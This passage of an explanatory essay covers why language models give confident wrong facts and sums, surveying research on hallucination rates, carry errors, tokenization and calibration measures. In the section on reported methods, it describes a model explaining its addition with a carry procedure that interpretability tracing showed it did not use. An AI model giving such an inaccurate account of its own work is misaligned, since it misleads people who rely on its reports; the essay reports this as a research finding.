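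These percentages, which range from 10% to 40%, are shares of the errors on questions that a model could otherwise answer, not of all factual errors. We should also expect some high-certainty errors, because hardly any measure of certainty would separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Simhi and colleagues therefore checked whether the same questions produced such errors in both settings. By the first-token measure, 18% to 36% of the questions that produced a high-certainty error in either setting did so in both. For random sets of errors of the same size, the overlap was only 3% to 13%. High-certainty errors therefore seem to be tied to particular questions and are not just noise.

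The Alice-Bob results are harder to interpret than the child results. The prompt describes Alice as the smarter student, says that most students get at most three of the four questions right, and advises guessing rather than leaving a blank. A model that continues this text with a wrong answer may be accurately predicting what a mediocre student would write. The child setting doesn't have this problem, and high-certainty errors occurred there too.

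In these errors, the model had the fact and was right to answer, but a change in the surrounding text was enough to change its answer. Neither a missing fact nor a misfiring "known entity" signal explains that. Having the model abstain whenever its certainty is low would not help much. Simhi and colleagues tried three versions of that remedy, and each left a notable share of the errors in place. A stricter threshold would catch more errors but also block more correct answers. Simhi and colleagues do not propose a solution, and their models are small by current standards.

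### Current error rates

Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced a test of factual recall in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. When the company launched it in November 2025, it reported that all but three of the models it tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one to a difficult question (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

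The company released a revised version in October 2026. It dropped questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, and added new ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the revised version has 3,000 questions, which models answer without tools such as web search. Another language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

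The test's "hallucination rate" is not the share of all answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of those it does not answer correctly.

Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say "I don't know"?* (2026) reports OpenAI's comparison of two of its own models on short factual questions. One model was right on 22% of the questions, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. The other was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. By the Artificial Analysis formula, their hallucination rates would be 33% and 99%, although they answered almost the same share of questions correctly.

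In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on the revised test, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so the model answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. Of the 21% of questions that it did not answer correctly, it therefore gave a wrong answer to roughly 57%, which is its hallucination rate.

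The lowest hallucination rate was about 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. The rate is a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, though it is easy to mistake for a share of all answers. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) describes Carbon's rate as the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. If Carbon met that mark, it failed to answer at most 55% of the questions correctly, and its wrong answers made up at most 2.3% of the total. That is far below Fable's 12%, but Fable may well have answered many more questions correctly.

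A low hallucination rate does not require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B placed third, at 8%. Judging by its name, it has only 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. When it did not answer correctly, it nearly always abstained or gave a partial answer. A user who wants facts would also need to look at accuracy.

The best results on the revised test are much better than those in an earlier snapshot of the original test, where Artificial Analysis listed a best accuracy of 57%, for GPT-5.5, and a lowest hallucination rate of 17%, for a version of Grok 4.20. Results from the two versions are not directly comparable, but the change suggests progress because the revised test has fewer easy questions and most models score lower on it.

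### What search can repair

Search works well when the model lacks a published fact, including one about events after its training, because the model then only has to copy it. Search would help with Kalai's birthday only if the date is online. The models in AA-Omniscience have no tools, so their error rates probably overstate how often a chatbot with search would get the same questions wrong.

But the model has to run a search first. If something like the "known entity" signal also influences whether a model searches, a familiar name could lead it to answer from memory when it shouldn't. That is a guess, but it would fit the Karpathy example. A search may also return nothing useful, and the model must then guess or abstain, as before. Kalai and colleagues point out that the usual way of scoring tests still favours guessing at that point. If the page it finds is wrong, the model may repeat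 the error.

A model can misreport even a reliable source. Voss cites a leaderboard from the company Vectara, updated in July 2026, that measures how often models add or change facts when summarising a given text. The rates were 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 5% for a Mistral model and 7% for GPT 5.4. These are not the newest models, but the task is about as favourable as it could be, because the prompt contains all the facts.

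Artificial Analysis runs a test with the legal AI company Harvey in which models write memos and other documents from case files. One language model lists claims that contradict the files, cite content that isn't in them or have no basis in them, and a second model reviews the list. A single serious error of this kind reduces the task's score to zero. Artificial Analysis introduced this rule after Harvey found that such errors were a main reason human experts preferred one of two otherwise thorough answers.

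The check does not cover citations to case law, which have caused some of the best-known problems with hallucination. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 after submitting research that cited invented cases. Searching a legal database for the name of an invented case would normally show that it does not exist, but someone would have to read the judgment to discover that a model had misstated what a real case decided.

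## How a model comes to give a wrong sum

A model can get a sum wrong even though the question contains every digit it needs and the rule for carrying is very widely taught. The rule starts with the rightmost digits, but a model writes its answer from the left.

### Carries and tokens

To add 147 and 255 on paper, a person starts with 7 + 5 = 12, writes the 2 and carries the 1. The middle column is then 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, so they write the 0 and carry another 1. The left column is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which gives 402. A model that answers directly has to write the 4 first, but whether that digit should be 3 or 4 depends on the sum of the units.

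In most sums, the last column doesn't affect the first digit of the answer. The middle column always produces a carry if its two digits add up to 10 or more, and never does if they add up to 8 or less, whatever arrives from the right. The next column matters only when they add up to exactly 9, which happens in one column in ten in random numbers. A method that uses only one neighbouring column is therefore usually right, which may be why training tends to produce something like it.

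Tokens add a second difficulty, because the usual way of building a token vocabulary merges the characters that most often occur together, regardless of place value. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) gives the example of a vocabulary that keeps 12345 whole but splits 12346 into 123 and 46, which makes it hard for a model to learn what each position means.

Fixed rules for splitting numbers into tokens are more regular, but they can still misalign the digit columns. GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, so 5555 becomes 555 and 5, and 6666 becomes 666 and 6. Their sum, 12221, becomes 122 and 21. The last token of the answer covers both the tens and the ones, while the last token of each input covers only the ones.

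### Many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the parts of a model that do arithmetic. They studied four open models, mainly Llama 3 8B, which treats any whole number up to 1,000 as one token. It therefore produces the answer to a short sum in a single step, so the order in which digits are written has no effect.

The researchers ran the model on one problem, replaced the activity of a single component with its activity on a different problem, and measured how far the probabilities of the two problems' answers moved. A large shift meant the component mattered. The components they found this way accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems it could solve. In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough to produce the right answers.

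Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. For 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the probability of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns that the problem fits, and each slightly raises the probability of 158. The model answers 158 because the neurons together raise its probability the most, although no single neuron calculates the result.

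Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models neither follow a general method nor recall memorised answers. Such a system has no step that guarantees the right result. For example, 156 also lies between 150 and 180, so the neuron described above supports it just as strongly, and only the other rules separate it from the correct answer.

The Anthropic researchers who found the "known entity" signal also traced an addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model answers 36 + 59, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, two paths run side by side:

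- One path estimates the size. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other path fixes the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer. If the estimate had been 88, the closest would have been 85. A mechanism like this could therefore produce an answer that is wrong by exactly ten, though this is an inference, since the researchers traced a sum that the model got right.

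The last-digit features are also active in text that doesn't look like a sum. For example, in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year of publication. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

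The split between size and last digit may reflect how models represent numbers. Models encode numbers as combinations of waves, according to earlier work that Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) review in *Close enough?* Slow waves track approximate size, and fast ones track remainders, such as the last digit. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found almost the same wave patterns across different families of models and could reduce arithmetic errors by making the patterns cleaner.

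Repeating waves can also be drawn as circles, as in Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*. To find the month six months after August, Llama 3.1 8B turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts that to February, without writing out any of these steps.

### The method a model reports

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the researchers traced the answer in that same conversation and found the two paths again, with no sign of a carried 1.

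The researchers think the model's explanation of how it adds differs from its actual calculation because it learned the two separately, and nothing in training requires them to match. It learned to explain addition from text in which people described their own methods, and it learned to add as training adjusted its parameters until the right totals became likely.

An explanation given afterwards is therefore poor evidence that a sum is right, since the same sentence about carrying the 1 could presumably follow a wrong total just as easily. The evidence for the mismatch comes from only one small model and a few short sums. The researchers say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

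When a model writes out steps before its answer, it reads them as part of the text it continues. Once it has written "7 + 5 = 12, carry 1", it no longer has to work out the carry in advance. The steps can still go wrong. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested three versions of a model that writes out its additions. They got 96.8% to 100% of sums right when a carry ran through every column, but only 65.6% to 73.8% when the digits suggested a long run of carries that did not happen. Misleading digits were evidently a bigger problem than long carries.

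### Borderline carries

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, proposed a simple rule to explain errors in sums written without working. Under this rule, a model writing a digit checks for a carry using only the column immediately to the right. If that column leaves the carry undecided, the model is equally likely to include it or leave it out. For 147 + 255, the middle digits add up to 9, so the rule predicts a first digit of 3 or 4 with equal probability.

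The first test used probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity, to find out what information Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B had available. Both models write one digit at a time. While the models were writing the hundreds digit of a sum, the probes identified the units digit less than 24% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The probes were notably more accurate on the tens digit.

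The researchers then gave the models sets of 100 sums, with a different pattern of carries in each set. Both models did well when there was no carry, as in 231 + 124, and when the tens column clearly produced one, as in 252 + 163. They struggled with the first digit when the tens added up to 9, whether the units produced a carry, as in 246 + 155, or not, as in 256 + 142.

Larger tokens did not remove the limit. Llama 3 8B writes the answer to 111,382 + 111,634 as two tokens, 223 and 016. The 3 at the end of the first token depends on a carry that starts two columns to its right, and in sums like this the model's accuracy on that digit dropped sharply.

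Baeumel and colleagues calculate that their rule should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time. Two digits can have 19 different totals, from 0 to 18, and the rule fails half the time on one of them:

(18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 19 = 0.974

The calculation overstates the accuracy that the rule predicts, because it treats all 19 totals as equally likely. In random numbers 9 is the most common total, at 10%, so the rule predicts an accuracy of about 95%. Mistral's measured accuracy was 95% to 97% and Gemma's was 97% to 98%. Gemma did better than the rule predicts, which suggests that it used some information from beyond the neighbouring column. The five sets of sums are stronger evidence for the rule than the closeness of the predicted and measured percentages.

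Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Shape of Addition* that distant columns do affect the model's answer, but imprecisely. They had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, add three ten-digit numbers in each of 10,000 problems. In their account, the model estimates a "carry potential" for each column, which is roughly the sum of everything to the right, written as a decimal. The true carry is the whole-number part of the potential. The model's estimate contains random noise, so it can be above 1 when the true potential is just below 1.

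In 347 + 252, the digits to the right of the hundreds column are 47 and 52, so the potential for that column is 0.47 + 0.52 = 0.99. The correct carry is 0 and the answer is 599, but a tiny upward error produces a carry of 1 and an answer of 699. With a noise standard deviation of about 0.05, which best fitted the Qwen3-4B data, the formula predicts a wrong carry here about 42% of the time. For 347 + 222, the potential is 0.69 and the predicted chance of error is practically zero.

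The measured errors followed this pattern, clustering where the potential was close to a whole number and rarely occurring halfway between whole numbers. When the researchers pushed the model's internal activity in the direction that represents a larger or smaller carry, the digit it wrote changed by one. Borderline cases needed a smaller push than clear ones.

The two accounts disagree about sums such as 340 + 250. The middle digits add up to 9, so the one-column rule predicts that the model will guess whether to carry into the hundreds and be wrong about half the time. In the other account, the potential is 0.90, and noise of 0.05 would push it past the threshold for a carry only about 2% of the time. The experiments used different models and tasks, so both accounts could be right about the models they describe. Both predict that errors should cluster at borderline carries and that the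 wrong digit should usually be off by one.

### Google's test of long sums

Bie and colleagues at Google looked for the same errors in much larger commercial models. They generated 10,000 sums, using 100 pairs of random numbers for every length from 1 to 100 digits, and asked for just the answer. The seven setups they tested were Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without code execution.

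The grading was lenient, since a reply that gave the right total and then replaced it with a wrong one would still pass. Even so, most of the models made a noticeable number of errors at just 20 digits. The paper does not state how much written reasoning the models could do before answering, which makes the results harder to compare with later tests.

Two types of error account for most of the mistakes. The first is an error at a close carry, a column that sums to 9 or 10. In 347 + 252, no column reaches 10:

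- hundreds: 3 + 2 = 5
- tens: 4 + 5 = 9
- units: 7 + 2 = 9

A model that wrongly carries a 1 from the tens column into the hundreds writes 699 instead of 599. The last two digits are right, and nothing about the number looks wrong.

The second type is an operand shift, where the model lines up one number in the wrong columns. The opening example, 555555 + 123456, had a shift of one place. With a shift of three places, the model in effect adds 555555000 and 123456 and gets 555678456. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as shifted if at least its first six digits matched the sum produced by a shift of up to ten places. A random answer would pass that test about one time in 50,000.

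| Model | Digits per token | Share of errors that the two types explain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | up to 3 | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | up to 3 | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | up to 3 | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6% |

These are shares of each model's errors, so a high figure does not mean the model made many errors. Close carries caused most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, and shifts caused most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Some of the remaining answers were far too long, occasionally by thousands of digits.

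The shifts seem to be related to tokens, since the models most often shifted a number by the width of one full token. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which group digits in threes, most often shifted it by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, which read single digits, usually shifted it by one.

GPT-5 was also more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three, so that every token held three digits. A 61-digit number, for example, fills 20 tokens and leaves one digit over. Tokens of mixed size seem to make alignment harder. But three-digit tokens are not necessarily worse overall, because models with single-digit tokens tended to make more shift errors.

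Close carries behave more like independent accidents. Suppose a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p and makes no other errors. If a sum contains n close carries, the chance of a completely correct answer is

(1 − p)ⁿ

About one column in five is a close carry, so a sum of two 20-digit numbers has about four. With p = 2%, the chance of a correct answer is 0.98⁴, or about 92%. A sum of two 75-digit numbers has about 15 close carries, so even with the same p, the chance falls to 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%.

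Bie and colleagues checked this on sums with exactly 15 close carries by counting how many of those carries each model got right before its first error. The counts were often close to what independent errors would produce, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several other models were less likely to make an error at the last close carry than the formula predicts.

### Other operations

Multiplication errors follow a different pattern. Bolton and colleagues asked five small open models to solve 16,991 multiplication problems without writing out intermediate steps. The problems ranged from one-digit numbers to three-digit numbers times four-digit numbers. Carry potential did not predict the errors of Qwen3.5-2B, the model they studied most closely. But when that model got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit and the correct one were both odd or both even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by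 chance.

Its wrong answers were also close to the right size, with an average error of 1.1%. A typical wrong answer for 47 × 38 would be 1766 instead of 1786, which is wrong only in the tens digit and would pass a rough check by estimation. The effect on the tens digit was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent from the Llama and Gemma models, so it is not a general pattern in multiplication errors.

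Ni reports that when models subtract a larger number from a smaller one, they often get the magnitude right but leave out the minus sign.

### Tests of models from late 2026

The models in Google's test date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones do much better. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) tested ten language models on 31 October 2026 with 220 problems, 20 at each length. The sums had numbers of 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 digits, and the products had numbers of 2 to 20 digits. The leading models could reason at length before answering.

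GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. None made an error on any product or on any sum of up to 100 digits. But each model was tested on only 60 sums in that range, so its true error rate on them could still be as high as about 5%.

All the models' errors came in sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Nine of Gemini 4 Argon's 13 failures were answers cut off by the output limit, so they were not hallucinations. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished their wrong answers, which differed from the correct totals in 1 to 637 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers had the same form as its right ones.

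Some of the improvement probably comes from written reasoning. Ni compared Gemini 3 with minimal and extended reasoning on basic number tasks, including arithmetic, comparison and conversion between formats. Extended reasoning raised accuracy from 63.4% to 85.0% on numbers of unfamiliar length, but lowered it from 92.5% to 86.4% on numbers of familiar length, so the extra steps also introduced errors. It also used about 21 times as many tokens per request.

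Bolton and colleagues contrast errors in arithmetic with what AI has achieved in research mathematics, including proofs of some of Paul Erdős's conjectures and a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the field's best-known open problems. The contrast is partly misleading because their own experiments used models of 3 billion parameters or fewer, which had to answer immediately, while a research system can work at length and correct itself. A proof also rarely depends on adding two 300-digit numbers in one attempt. Ordinary sums are no longer difficult for the strongest models, and the remaining errors are in calculations that few people would attempt without a computer.

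### What a calculator repairs

A short Python program removes both main types of error, misjudged carries and shifted columns, because Python adds whole numbers of any length exactly. The remaining errors in Google's test were skipped tool calls and miscopied totals, which came from the steps before and after the program ran.

Mohsenvand measured how reliably a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, calls a calculator. With four examples in its prompt, it did so in 81% of the cases that required one. Special training raised this to 99%. Even then, the model set up the wrong calculation in about 7% of word problems, an error the calculator can't correct. Its score on a fresh set of school word problems also fell after the training, from 55% to 49%.

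On those school problems, ordinary code did the calculations that the model requested. In the 220-problem comparison, Mohsenvand also tested a calculator in which the small language model itself did the arithmetic. Software showed the model one column at a time, starting from the right, and the model returned the column's total, including any carry. Each column has 242 possible inputs (2 × 11 × 11), because the incoming carry has two possible values and each of the two cells has eleven (a digit or a blank). Mohsenvand trained the model on all 242, checked every one, and proved that a model that passes this check adds numbers of any length correctly, provided the software presents the columns properly. The system solved all 220 problems.

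Mohsenvand also proved that no finite set of tests can give this guarantee for a model that can read its own earlier steps, as chatbots do. For any such set, some model could pass every test and still fail on a longer problem.

A related experiment shows that a model can score well despite a known weakness. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote an addition procedure directly into the parameters of two small models, without training them. In all ten attempts, the models got every test sum right, for numbers of 1 to 30 digits. But the procedure looks only a limited number of columns ahead, so a run of five to eight columns that each sum to 9 can still cause a wrong answer. In random numbers, any given five columns have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of forming such a run.

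## What it means for a model to be confident

The replies "03-07" and "5679006" look equally confident because neither contains a hedge. But researchers use "confidence" for at least four different things, and one answer can score high on some and low on others.

### Four kinds of confidence

Tone is how sure the wording sounds, and it is the only kind of confidence that every reader sees. "Definitely 3 July", "3 July" and "possibly 3 July" make the same claim in different tones. Tone is hard to turn into a number, because people read a hedge as a range of confidence levels. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that various phrases conveyed. For English phrases, the range was about 23 percentage points wide on average. Japanese speakers gave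 their language's firmest phrases lower values than speakers of the other six languages gave theirs.

Token probability is the probability that the model assigns to the tokens it writes. When the software doesn't reveal this probability, researchers can repeat the question and count how often the same answer appears. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give the example of asking 100 times who directed *Fight Club*. The model's confidence in David Fincher would be about 95% if 95 replies name him, and about 40% if only 40 do and the rest name Sofia Coppola or Quentin Tarantino.

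The count also depends on the temperature setting. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 60% and the only alternative has 40%. The first answer appears in about 60% of replies at a temperature of 1, about 69% at 0.5, and all of them under greedy decoding. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1, the value that developers typically use in training.

A model's stated confidence is the probability it gives, when asked, that its answer is right. The model generates this number as text, so it may not match the token probabilities of the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) distinguishes two possible sources for the number: a direct readout of the token probabilities and a separate evaluation of the answer. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with token probability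 in 30 open models and found an average correlation of only 0.135 across individual answers.

The fourth kind is signals in the model's internal activity that a probe can read. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) suggests that stated confidence and token probability each capture only part of a richer internal signal.

DeepSeek-V3 stated "03-07" firmly, but it gave three different dates in three samples, which suggests that the token probability of "03-07" was not very high. If one date had a probability of 90% and the rest shared the remainder, three samples would all differ about 3% of the time. At 50%, they would all differ half the time, so one date could still have had a probability of around 50%. Nobody asked the model to state its confidence, and it could have added "95%" or "10%" to the same date. A probe might have found that Kalai's name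 was unfamiliar to the model or, as with Karpathy, that the name was familiar but the fact was missing.

The wrong sum could combine the four differently. GPT-5's tokenizer would split 5679006 into 567, 900 and 6. Suppose a model gives the first token a probability of 55% and each of the other two 98%, because they follow almost automatically once a number is in the wrong columns. The whole answer then has a probability of about 53%, and the model would often give a different total if asked again. Its tone would still be firm, and it might well state a confidence of 99%, since people rarely write about simple addition tentatively.

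### The probability of a wording and the probability of a claim

A model can answer a question about the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use this example to show why the probability of one wording is a poor measure of confidence in an answer. If the three wordings have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 15%, no single one exceeds 50%, but the model answers Paris 95% of the time. The probability of making a claim is a sum:

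P(claim | question) = Σ P(wording | question), over every wording that makes the claim

Nobody can list every wording of an answer, so Nakkiran and colleagues sample many replies and have another language model reduce each to a short answer. The "semantic confidence" is the share of replies that give the most common answer. The birthday prompt avoided most of the wording problem by fixing the date format.

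An answer's probability also tends to fall as the answer gets longer. A 60-digit total takes 20 three-digit tokens, and if each has a probability of 99%, the whole total has a probability of 82%. A date made of three such tokens has a probability of 97%. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) explains that researchers often correct for length by taking the nth root of the probability of an n-token answer. Both answers then score 99%, but this score is no longer the chance of producing the answer. For the wrong sum above, the score would be 81%, while the chance of producing it is 53%.

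Even the sum over all wordings only measures how likely the model is to make a claim, and a widely repeated falsehood can have a high probability. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that token probabilities are estimates of which text comes next, not of how strongly anyone believes a proposition. It proposes asking the model "Is it the case that p?" and calculating

credence in p = P(agreement) / (P(agreement) + P(disagreement))

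"Yes", "sure" and similar replies count as agreement. If the replies that agree have a total probability of 60% and those that disagree have 20%, the credence is 60 / (60 + 20), or 75%.

Keeling and Street object that formulas of this sort leave out replies such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express a degree of confidence, and that rewording a question without changing its meaning can change the result. The formula also allows a model to have a credence of 75% in 3 July and 75% in 15 June, although Kalai cannot have been born on both. Keeling and Street consider it plausible that language models have degrees of belief, but find the evidence inconclusive. The measures below can be used either way, because they need only a confidence score for each reply and a judgment of whether the reply is right.

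### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy at every level. For any confidence p,

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

A calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Calibration is a property of many answers together, so one wrong answer at 80% does not show that a model is miscalibrated.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average gap. Researchers sort N answers into bins by confidence, and for each bin b, containing n_b answers, they compare the accuracy with the average confidence:

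ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence c in each answer and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c − y)²

For both measures, lower is better and 0 is perfect. Discrimination is the ability of a confidence score to separate right answers from wrong ones, and the usual measure of it is AUROC:

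AUROC = P(a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one)

Ties count as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get six right. Model A gives a confidence of 90% every time. Model B gives 95% when it is right and 85% when it is wrong. The table also includes a model that always gives 60%, an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026).

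| | Model A | Model B | Always 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Model A's ECE is 0.30, the gap between its 90% confidence and its 60% accuracy. Its Brier score is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33. Its AUROC is 0.5 because its correct and incorrect answers all have the same confidence, so every comparison between them is a tie.

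Model B's confidence is 5 points too low on its right answers and 85 points too high on its wrong ones, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. Its Brier score is (6 × 0.05² + 4 × 0.85²) / 10 = 0.29. B is worse calibrated than A, but a user who accepts only the answers B gives with more than 90% confidence gets all six right answers and no wrong ones.

B's ECE depends on the number of bins. With ten bins of equal width, as in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026), confidences of 85% and 95% fall into separate bins and the ECE is 0.37. With five, they share a bin with an average confidence of 91% and an accuracy of 60%, and the ECE drops to 0.31.

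The Brier score combines two parts, one for calibration and one for how well the confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones. Model A's 0.33 consists of 0.09 for poor calibration and 0.24 for failing to separate them. All of Model B's 0.29 comes from poor calibration. An engineer could fix B by replacing every 95% with 100% and every 85% with 0%. The best fix for A would be to replace 90% with 60%, which would make it perfectly calibrated but would still not show which four answers are wrong.

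Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense favour calibration, because AUROC doesn't show whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Yona and colleagues favour discrimination. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting the error rate to 5% by withholding the least confident answers would also discard 52% of the right ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss would still be about 28%. Discrimination seems more useful to a reader who wants to know whether an answer is a hallucination, but someone who takes "90%" at face value also needs calibration.

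*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega et al., 2026) reports a recent case of poor calibration. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to prove or disprove. Its average stated confidence was 61.7%, but it resolved only 10.3%. The ECE was 0.513, almost exactly the gap between the two, which implies that the model was overconfident at practically every confidence level. Its Brier score was 0.351, whereas a constant forecast of 10.3% would have scored about 0.09. However, the model was forecasting its success rather than judging finished answers. Choosing problems by its own high estimates would also tend to exaggerate its overconfidence.

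### Three claims about equal confidence

The statement that models deliver hallucinations "with the same confidence" as correct answers could mean any of three things, and different evidence would refute each:

- **Wrong answers sound like right ones.** This would be false if hedges appeared clearly more often in wrong answers than in right ones.
- **Confidence does not separate wrong answers from right ones.** An AUROC clearly above 0.5 would refute this for the measure of confidence in question.
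- **False facts and wrong sums get equal confidence.** A consistent difference between them, in the same model and by the same measure, would refute this.

A fair test of tone needs a prompt that leaves room for hedging, and the birthday and addition prompts left little. A model that began every answer with "I think" would be consistent with the claim about tone, but few people would call it confident.

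AUROC can be calculated separately for token probability, stated confidence and a probe, so one measure of confidence might separate right answers from wrong ones when another does not. If token probability separated them but tone did not, a warning would have been available in the software but not shown to the reader. Poor calibration alone would not support the claim, as Model B shows. A test also needs far more than ten answers, because randomly shuffling B's ten scores would separate right from wrong perfectly once in 210 tries on average.

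Testing facts and sums together can give misleading results. Suppose a model reports 95% confidence in its answer to every sum and gets them all right, but reports 60% confidence in its answer to every birthday question and gets them all wrong. The combined AUROC is 1, but the confidence scores only distinguish sums from birthday questions.

To compare a model's confidence in false facts with its confidence in wrong sums, researchers need to allow for length, since a long total has a lower probability than a date even when the model is equally sure of each token. The two sets of questions should also be about equally hard for the model. If most of the sums are easy, its few wrong answers might come only from extreme cases, such as 300-digit numbers. To conclude that the model is equally confident in both, researchers would have to decide beforehand how small a gap counts as none, because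 failing to find a difference doesn't establish equality.

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) has roughly the right design. It tests GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 500 questions from Mathematics Stack Exchange, 400 logic puzzles and separate sets of factual questions. But the mathematics questions are non-trivial problems written by users, so even a clear difference between question types would not show how the models handle simple arithmetic.

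### Whether these failures are all miscalibration

In November 2026, Hu, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that many separate failures of language models are "facets of miscalibration". They distinguish four types:

- Probabilistic miscalibration: the model's outputs do not follow the distribution that a prompt specifies. Asked for a random number from 1 to 10, GPT-4o may answer 7 more than 60% of the time.
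- Semantic miscalibration: expressed confidence does not reflect correctness. Hallucination belongs here, and so does a confident answer that "strawberry" contains two Rs.
- Distributional miscalibration: the model produces only a narrow part of the range of valid answers, such as stories that give every Black character the same few slang words.
- Metacognitive miscalibration: the model misjudges its own competence, for example by spending nearly 1,000 tokens on 2 + 3.

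For each failure, Hu and colleagues ask which distribution the model produces and which one it should match. This is a useful way to decide what to measure. Developers seem to neglect these measurements, since Hu and colleagues found no calibration metrics in any of the reports they checked on major models released after GPT-4.

The argument is much weaker as an explanation of wrong answers. With better calibration, DeepSeek-V3 might have counted the Ds in DEEPSEEK and answered "2, but I am only 10% sure", which would be more honest but still wrong. Spelling the word out corrected the count. Kalai and colleagues attribute the miscount to a "poor model", one that does not fit the task well, and invented birthdays to facts without a pattern. Calling both errors semantic miscalibration hides this difference in cause.

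The theorem about unseen birthdays shows that calibration can even require errors. Hu and colleagues could fairly reply that semantic miscalibration concerns expressed confidence, and that a date stated without a caveat expresses far more confidence than a probability of 1/365 warrants. But this explains only why the model gave the false date without a warning.

Some confident errors involve no miscalibration. Hu and colleagues accept that a calibrated model still makes errors. If such a model gives 2,000 answers at 95% confidence, about 100 will be wrong. Yona and colleagues call errors of this kind "honest mistakes" and think that only more knowledge can remove them. If 600 answers were wrong, the model would be miscalibrated, but only the 500 errors beyond the expected 100 would be evidence of that.

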